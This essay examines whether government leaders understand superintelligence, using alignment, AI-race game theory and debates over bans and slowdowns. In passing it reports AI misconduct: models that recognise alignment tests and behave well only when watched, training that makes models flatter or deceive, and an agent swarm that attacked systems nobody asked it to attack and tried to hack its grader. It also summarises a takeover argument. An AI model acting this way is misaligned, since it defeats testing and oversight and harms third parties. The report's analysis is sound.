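# Do government leaders understand superintelligence well enough to make sound decisions about it?

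## What a leader would need to understand

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans at almost all intellectual tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, but presidents, ministers and legislators are already making decisions about safety rules, chip exports, research money and relations with rival states. These decisions affect whether superintelligence will exist, how soon, and who will control it. To understand what they are deciding, leaders first need to know a few terms.

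Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions of AGI vary, so a forecast of its arrival means little without the definition used. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Politicians use these terms loosely. Since September 2026, President Donald Trump has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term alone no longer shows what a speaker means.

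Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. If alignment fails, the result could be loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the scientific assessment that governments asked for at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent systems. It proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Two officials who seem to disagree about whether loss of control is a present danger may be using different definitions.

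Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which may speed up progress. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines the full form as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. That has not happened, but a partial form has.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best models now work as agents that, given a goal, write and run code for hours without help. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could manage software tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could measure, and newer models have followed. AI also does much of the work of making AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent in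 early 2025. METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

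Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do or give robust, quantifiable assurance that it will not do harm, according to Bengio and colleagues. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), still gave "uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

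### Five things to grasp

To make sound decisions about superintelligence, a leader needs some grasp of how fast capability may grow, what safety tests can and cannot show, how rival firms and states may react, and how uncertain all of this is. The leader also needs to understand that developers train a model's behaviour rather than write it line by line. This does not require being able to build a model, just as a health minister does not need to be able to perform surgery.

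A programmer can fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line and changing it, but a frontier model's behaviour isn't written in lines of code. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is called a weight. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model works through huge amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes, and it learns the patterns in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward good results. Kaplan says the model learns in this stage to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they have to find out by experiment what the model has learnt. Sometimes it learns the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues note that optimising too hard for human approval can make models flatter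 or deceive. A minister who pictures ordinary software will mistake bad behaviour for a bug that a company could remove by a legal deadline, when the company can only train the model again, add filters and monitors, and retest it.

Anthropic estimates that the length of task a model can complete has been doubling about every four months, where it used to double every seven. At that rate, task length grows eightfold a year, so a law that took two years to come into force would apply to systems handling tasks 64 times as long as those its drafters knew. The trend may not hold. Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls for want of chips, electricity or a new idea, which it thinks unlikely; AI does most of the research while people keep choosing its direction; or AI builds its own successors. The slowest step in the process limits even rapid progress, and at Anthropic human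 review of code has already become a slow step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability.

Single figures about the speed of AI progress are easy to misread. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Four months later, Anthropic's figure was 12 hours. Some of that gap is progress, but Anthropic's figure is for tasks the model completes half the time, a much looser standard than "reliably". A leader who read both figures without that detail would badly misjudge the pace.

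Safety tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't or won't. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI investigators to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot, a temptation that testers plant to see whether a model will misbehave. A clean result on an alignment test may therefore mean that the model is generally well behaved, or that it behaved well because it recognised the test.

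Tests can also make models look more useful than they are. In a March 2026 entry, METR found that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automated test. Experts can also disagree about what a result means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much unpublished data. A head of government would naturally ask whether the models had passed, but there was no agreed answer.

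A leader also has to work out whether a given measure would change what rivals do, and how anyone would know. Anthropic says that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. If a single company stopped, that would mostly change who was in front. An effective pause would require several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. Checking would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic is one of the competitors, and this argument excuses it for carrying on, but the argument could still be right. Bengio and colleagues, who are not selling a model, also describe competitive pressure to give up risk reduction for faster releases.

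In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits, based partly on a measure called pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how well a raw model compresses text. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever a model gained in that second stage of training. A leader who didn't know this would struggle to judge the proposal.

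All of the above is uncertain. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A busy leader who read only the summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) would see "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", with no range.

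Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *General capability*. No measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of extra capability, the way one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of extra heat. If Lewis is right, a finding that AI is improving "twice as fast" partly reflects the measure chosen. Governments still have to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

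### Awareness, comprehension and judgement

"Understanding" covers at least three different achievements, and a leader can have one without the others.

Awareness is knowing that the issue exists and that experts take it seriously. A prime minister who tells parliament that leading scientists worry about humans losing control of AI shows awareness, though it may be an aide's. Comprehension is being able to explain why control may be hard, how fast AI may advance and what is uncertain. A reporter might ask a minister, off script, why AI companies don't just program their models to obey. The minister would show comprehension by explaining that developers train models and cannot read off what the models have learnt, and that a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested.

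Judgement means basing choices on evidence and being ready to change them if the evidence changes. A president would show judgement by announcing that companies must halt a certain kind of training if outside evaluators find that AI can do the research unaided, and then enforcing the halt when they find it. Relaxing a rule because the danger behind it has failed to appear would also show judgement. Good judgement need not take much comprehension, since a leader who knows little may choose well by picking good advisers and listening to them. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee it, because a leader who could pass an exam on reinforcement learning may still ignore every warning.

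No study measures awareness, comprehension and judgement together in the people who make the decisions. Awareness is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can ask about it or look for it in speeches. Measuring comprehension requires something like an oral exam, which heads of government do not take. Measuring judgement would require knowing what a leader would have done if the evidence had been different, which a researcher cannot observe.

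Public statements and surveys are both imperfect evidence of what leaders understand. Public statements may be tactical. A president who privately fears loss of control may talk only about jobs and foreign rivals because voters and other governments are listening, and a minister who privately doubts the danger may exaggerate it to win a budget. Surveys offer more privacy but rely on self-report. METR (2026) warned about its own survey on AI tool use that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Even people who work with AI every day may misjudge its effects. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. A legislator rating their own grasp of alignment has less to go on than researchers describing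 their own work. Surveys of politicians also face a selection effect, because those who agree to answer questions about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

Decisions are in one way firmer evidence of understanding than statements, because leaders give something up to make them. But a decision that an observer dislikes does not prove ignorance. A leader who refuses to slow AI development may never have heard the case for doing so, or may have followed it closely and concluded that rivals would not stop. A leader who supports a pause may have studied the question carefully or only seen one alarming headline. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the leader's reasons, such as what they had read, which objections they answered and whether they later changed course.

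### Who decides, and what they see

The word "policymaker" covers people in quite different positions. Heads of government can issue orders, direct agencies and negotiate with other states. They can get classified briefings and telephone the chief executive of any AI company, but they have very little time to read. Legislators write laws and budgets and can call witnesses, and most of them work from public documents, hearings and whatever lobbyists bring them. Security officials advise on policy and carry it out. They may see intelligence on foreign programmes and test results that companies don't publish, and their jobs train them to look for adversaries. Staff often read the most and draft the bills, speeches and briefing notes, but they have no formal power to decide anything. One group's understanding is therefore weak evidence of another's. For example, a survey in which legislative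 aides explain alignment correctly is little help in judging what a president understands.

What leaders can learn about AI depends heavily on what the companies choose to show. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that outsiders cannot see what happens there, and proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and where the computing power goes. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported in June that the company also planned to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement. Some researchers distrust the message. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was quoted in Scientific American calling it a "hype train". Officials without their own access to the labs have trouble checking either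 side's claims. The companies may also have more capable models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, drew attention to a model that Anthropic had kept for internal use. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

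## How a gap in understanding changes decisions, in theory

Learning more about AI improves a leader's decision only if it could change that decision. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows when it could.

A leader has to choose between racing to build superintelligence and slowing down. Racing leads to a catastrophe with probability p. The catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, where a unit is a common measure for everything the leader wants to avoid, from deaths to lost income. Slowing down halves the probability, but it does 10 units of harm by delaying benefits and letting rivals gain ground.

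The expected loss from racing is 1,000p, the loss from the catastrophe times its probability. The expected loss from slowing down is 500p + 10, so racing is better only if p is below 2%. If one expert puts p at 5% and another puts it at 50%, both estimates give the leader reason to slow down. If they put it at 1% and 3%, the leader's choice depends on which of them is right, even though their estimates are much closer together.

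### What knowledge is worth

Suppose the leader thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, which is above the threshold, so the leader slows down. The table gives the expected loss from each course, in units.

| | If p is 0.1% | If p is 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Slow down | 10.5 | 35 | 22.75 |
| Learn p, then choose | 1 | 35 | 18 |

Learning p first reduces the average loss by 4.75 units. Counting only losses beyond the risk that remains even after slowing down gives the same figure. The uninformed leader then loses 10 for certain. The informed leader loses 10 if p is 5%, but only 0.5 (the extra risk from racing) if p is 0.1%, so the average is 5.25.

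In this case, understanding helps the leader only if superintelligence is less dangerous than they assumed, because they can then avoid an unnecessary slowdown. A leader who would otherwise have raced would benefit only from learning that it is more dangerous than they assumed.

Economists call the 4.75 units the value of information. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) traces the standard framework to David Blackwell's 1951 work. A decision-maker starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world, observes something, revises the probabilities and then acts. Free information cannot make the decision-maker worse off on average, because they could always ignore it. But this assumes that they know what the possibilities are and that nobody else reacts to what they learn, and leaders dealing with AI often can't count on either assumption.

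Real briefings are also unreliable. If a briefing on p is right 80% of the time, a reassuring one lowers the leader's estimate to about 1.1%, which is low enough to justify racing, and the briefing is worth 2.3 units. If it is right only 60% of the time, a reassuring one still leaves the estimate at 2.06%. The leader would then slow down regardless of the briefing, so it is worth nothing. A leader who ignores contradictory or self-interested advice, such as some of what AI companies offer, may be acting sensibly.

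### Ignorance or incentives

A leader might count only a tenth of the catastrophe, perhaps because most of the victims would be foreigners or because it would come after the leader had left office. This leader would treat the catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, so racing would seem better whenever 50p is less than 10, which raises the threshold to 20%. On learning that p is 5%, the leader would still race, expecting to lose 5 units by racing and 12.5 by slowing down. For everyone together, the expected loss is 50 units from racing and 35 from slowing down. Better briefings would not change the leader's decision. Voters, courts or other governments would have to change what the leader stands to lose.

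Caring too little is only one possible reason for a leader to race at a known risk of 5%. Another leader might count the whole catastrophe but believe that slowing down would remove only a twentieth of the risk, because rivals would carry on. That leader's threshold is also 20%. The same is true of a leader who believes that slowing down would mean a loss of 100 units, because a hostile state would get ahead. All three know p and make the same choice. Evidence about how rivals would behave might change the minds of the two who are worried about rivals, but not the mind of the one who discounts the victims.

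*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that well-informed states will race. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure at once because its rival could defeat it, while misalignment is a later risk. But the formula doesn't account for a catastrophe that hits both states, so the prediction of a race follows largely from the assumption that leaders care only about relative power.

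Some behavioural evidence suggests that rivalry affects decisions separately from ignorance. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that racing serves a state's interests. They argue that supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their view, racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right about opponents, slowing down removes more of the danger than it would if rivals' plans were fixed, and racing stops being worthwhile at a lower level of risk. This disagreement is about facts, so a leader who races because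 of a mistaken view of rivals has a gap in understanding, even if that leader knows the technical risks well.

When there are several leaders, one leader's underestimate of p can put everyone at risk, even if the others' estimates are accurate or too high. Suppose p is really 3%, four leaders estimate it at 3% or more, and a fifth estimates it at 1%. The fifth races, and everyone bears the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse" and says that even responsible actors are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome.

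### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how rivals affect each other's caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

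A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, teams tend to differ widely in skill, and a team gains little by being less safe.

For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

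In the first, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, both choosing a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the AI causes a disaster half the time. For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

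If each team knows only its own skill, strong teams can be careful, while weak teams take risks. The danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only when all the other teams are weak too.

When everyone's skill is public, the leading team sets its safety level at the gap in skill between itself and the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, again up to a maximum of 1. A team that is far ahead takes full precautions, while one that is barely ahead cuts them until the runner-up has no reason to try to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%.

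The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the levels of skill they might have:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum skill 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum skill 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge in the high-enmity race but safer in the other. Adding competitors usually increases the risk, and a third team in the high-enmity race would raise the three figures to 33%, 50% and 53%.

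In the model, "information" means knowledge of how skilled the teams are. Every team already knows exactly how much danger goes with each level of safety, and the teams take large risks anyway because of their incentives. The model doesn't cover what would happen if leaders who had underestimated the danger came to understand it, so it isn't an argument for keeping leaders uninformed about AI risk.

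Earlier work also found that public information can hurt everyone. In *The value of information in risk sharing environments with unawareness*, Galanis cites Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that it can hurt risk-averse people who are fully insured. For example, if everyone learned today whose house would burn down next year, nobody could share that risk any more.

### What the result depends on

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth almost any risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter for "decisiveness", or how strongly a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. In one set of calculations, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a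 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example of how private information can intensify a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The United States couldn't check his claims and feared that it was behind, so it built missiles quickly. When it learnt the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A single example can't prove the model right, but in this case more knowledge about a rival might have reduced the pressure to race.

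Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be. A Lawfare article argues that the race metaphor is misleading because AI competition has no finish line. If so, a small lead may not justify much danger. A leader who wrongly believes that a one-month lead will decide the outcome has more reason to cut safety than a better-informed leader would.

Another assumption is that the most a team can lose in a disaster equals the value of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and if a state races and wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The main variable is how bad losing control would be, relative to the value of winning safely.

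For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the equations give two thresholds. If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both states race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause, and each would pause even if the other raced. Between these thresholds, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Teaching one leader about the danger may then not be enough, because that leader also has to believe that the rival understands the danger and will hold back.

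In this model, states are more cautious when they are less certain about the technology. Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers the two turning points to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state can no longer be confident that a sprint would be worthwhile. So a leader who becomes convinced that superintelligence is achievable, and learns nothing else, has more reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues point out that decisions depend on the perceived cost of losing control, which makes their model more useful than the original for studying leaders' understanding. But the model gives both states the same estimate of that cost and treats each state as a single rational actor. They acknowledge that different beliefs could change the result and that a US president must also consider elections. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence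 until it is safe. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a reason for some caution about their confidence that governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause.

Incentives can also change while everyone's understanding stays the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise that whoever wins will donate a large share of any enormous profits. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 pledge half the winnings to causes that both value as highly as their own profits. Their enmity effectively falls to 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.25 doubles its safety level from 0.25 to 0.5. Bova and colleagues recognise the proposal's main weakness, which is that the winner might become powerful enough to break the promise.

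A LessWrong reader raised a simpler objection in the discussion *AI arms race*. Teams may need some kinds of safety just to make an AI work in the real world, so precautions may not always slow them down. This seems right for ordinary reliability, but it is much less clear for precautions against an AI that performs well while people are watching and misbehaves later.

### Why a busy politician may not learn

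Learning takes time that a politician could spend on a budget or a war. If the leader in the example would have to neglect other work worth 6 units to study AI properly, and knowing p is worth only 4.75, the leader should not study it. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. Voters are the classic case. A single vote almost never decides an election, so few people have much reason to study the candidates' policies.

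The argument applies much better to legislators than to heads of government. If a legislator has a one in a hundred chance of casting the deciding vote on whether to slow down, knowing p is worth about 0.05 units through that vote, so almost any other use of an afternoon is better than learning it. For a president who can make the decision alone, knowing p is worth the full 4.75 units. Presidents have less time, but they can have someone competent do the reading and report back. So even if a legislator can reasonably know little about alignment, it would be unreasonable for a president to have no adviser who knows a lot.

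But rational ignorance depends on leaders guessing how valuable the knowledge would be before they have it. A leader who sees a 1% chance that p is 5% and a 99% chance that it is 0.1% will race, and will value learning the truth at only 0.15 units. If the evidence supported even odds, this leader would be undervaluing the briefing by a factor of about 30 and would turn it down. That decision would seem sensible to both the leader and outsiders. Leaders therefore need some basic awareness of the subject before they can judge whether to learn more, and it often comes unrequested from an adviser, a rival or a crisis.

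By the same reasoning, it can also be reasonable for leaders to ignore talk of superintelligence because they consider it hype. If p is 0.1% and the evidence for that is good, more study would waste their time. Whether their ignorance is reasonable depends on the evidence available to them when they chose not to look, so an observer can't judge it just from the fact that they never read a paper on alignment.

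### Grasping the power but not the control problem

A leader who learns only some of the relevant facts can make a worse choice than one who learns none. The leader in the earlier example, who thinks p averages 2.55% and that slowing down would cost 10 units, slows down. Suppose this leader then gets an accurate briefing on how much military and economic power superintelligence would bring, and now thinks slowing down would cost 40 units. The threshold for racing rises to 8%. The briefing didn't cover why AI might be hard to control, so the leader's estimate of p stays at 2.55%, and the leader races.

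Suppose p is really 12%. Racing then has an expected loss of 120 units and slowing down a loss of 100, so slowing down is the better choice. A fully informed leader would choose it, and the ignorant leader would choose it by luck. If p were 5%, racing would be better and the half-informed leader would have chosen correctly. Partial understanding does harm only when the missing knowledge would have reversed the decision.

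*The Value of Information Under Unawareness* (Galanis) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model of a single decision-maker. Someone may have correct beliefs about everything they are aware of and understand their options clearly, but still misread new information because they are unaware of something else. Information can then have negative value, which the standard theory rules out.

Leaders may well learn about the power superintelligence could bring before they learn how it could harm the country that builds it. "Whoever builds this will dominate" fits in a sentence and resembles what security officials already know about weapons. The risk to the builder takes longer to explain because it follows from the limits of training and testing. A leader who hears only that AI is "dangerous" may think this means in the hands of an enemy.

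In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that campaigners against superintelligence are causing this mistake. He predicts that if they convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, the government will "drive research and development for military purposes", as he says it has done with every powerful new technology of the past century, rather than regulate AI to a halt.

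Landau-Taylor's main evidence is what happened when the same campaigners spoke to entrepreneurs. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event run by an institute that warned about AI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor says he asked two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether raising awareness might speed up the research, and that both agreed it might.

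This history shows that warnings can attract people to a technology, but it is weaker evidence that half-understanding is dangerous. Musk and Sutskever had heard the argument about control and had signed a letter about safety. They worked on the technology anyway, perhaps because they trusted themselves more than whoever would otherwise build it first. Incentives or overconfidence seem to explain their decision better than a lack of understanding does.

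A commenter on the LessWrong post *We're all in this together* argues that campaigners should think about how their descriptions of superintelligence sound to people in government. An official who hears that a superintelligence could coordinate drone strikes and depose entire governments within hours might well want one.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the warnings exaggerated what AI could do. He thinks this helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to national survival, and that it may partly explain why Pete Hegseth pushed so hard when Anthropic resisted military uses of its models. Marcus offers no direct evidence of what Hegseth believed, so that explanation is a guess. In his account, officials misjudge AI's power as well as its danger. His low estimate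 of current AI is hard to reconcile with models that can complete programming tasks lasting many hours. But even if he underestimates AI, leaders could still overrate how much a short lead would bring them, and that error would push them to race just as surely.

Governments' responses have also been more mixed than Landau-Taylor predicts. Roussel and colleagues list what followed the public warnings of 2023: a US executive order that required developers to share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park, and new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. These steps show that officials who hear about powerful AI sometimes respond with caution, although other pressures may have contributed and the steps did not stop anyone from racing.

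*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how a warning can speed up a rival even when it is accurate and fully believed. In the model, a laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and can publish it so that others can protect themselves. A competitor that believes the warning sees more risk in rushing ahead. But it also infers that the laboratory may be ahead, because dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, and that catching up is therefore worth more. If this second effect is strong enough, the competitor sometimes speeds up. The laboratories furthest ahead have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often.

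In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident, so the result is not a reason for laboratories to stay silent. When a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it publishes only if that protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. If someone pays laboratories to publish, their warnings may no longer reduce the overall risk, because a laboratory may then issue one that does more to speed up its rival than to protect anyone.

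## What informed people disagree about

In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning superintelligence. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). People who have worked on AI for many years also disagree about a ban, so a leader's policy alone can't show whether the leader understands the subject.

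Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, how much slowing down would reduce the danger, and what a country would lose by slowing down. These are the quantities in the earlier example of a leader deciding whether to race. Two people can agree on how developers train a model and what tests can show, and still reach different conclusions because one thinks China would respect a ban and the other doesn't.

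### Prohibiting superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for a worldwide ban on superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI rather than write it. Because training rewards behaviour, they argue, a model may end up with goals quite unlike the ones its developers intended, and the difference may not show while the model is weak. A superintelligence with such goals could pursue them better if people were unable to interfere and if it controlled the resources people need to live. It could also win any conflict. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

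Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act before "another warning shot" (summary of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti, 2026). One reason for urgency is that companies can drop their own safeguards. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026, written with Miotti) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had become too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework.

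It is difficult to define what a ban on superintelligence would prohibit. Senator Bernie Sanders has backed a ban in the United States. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. Supporters could tie a ban to something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. But developers keep getting more capability out of the same computing power, so the limit would have to keep falling.

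Enforcement is a bigger problem. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI is simple, because such AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power. He also argued that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on and nobody could make them stop. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) had already argued that AGI is not inevitable and proposed a way to prevent it.

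Neither side can be sure whether states could enforce a ban on superintelligence, because no group of states has ever tried to ban a technology like it. Predicting whether they could takes political judgment more than knowledge of neural networks, so an experienced arms-control negotiator might do it better than an AI researcher.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on their book's website, that people fail to see the danger mainly because they don't yet understand it. That may be true of many officials, but it can't explain all the opposition to a ban, because Amodei, who has worked on AI risk since 2016 and knows the argument well, still rejects a halt.

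### Slowing down together

In January 2026, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he had changed his mind, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

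Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk endorsed the call for an AI slowdown on the day it appeared, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The basic argument for a slowdown is that safety work takes time. Developers need to learn how to make each new generation of AI safe before they build it. AI can do much of this research, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that how long the AI has to do it still matters.

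Amodei adds that extra time would be more useful now than it was a few years ago. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about aligning more advanced ones. Researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A leader who opposed a pause in 2023 but supports a slowdown now could therefore be consistent.

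His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout.

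Dave Karpf, a longstanding critic of technology executives, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't trust the people running it to slow it down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties.

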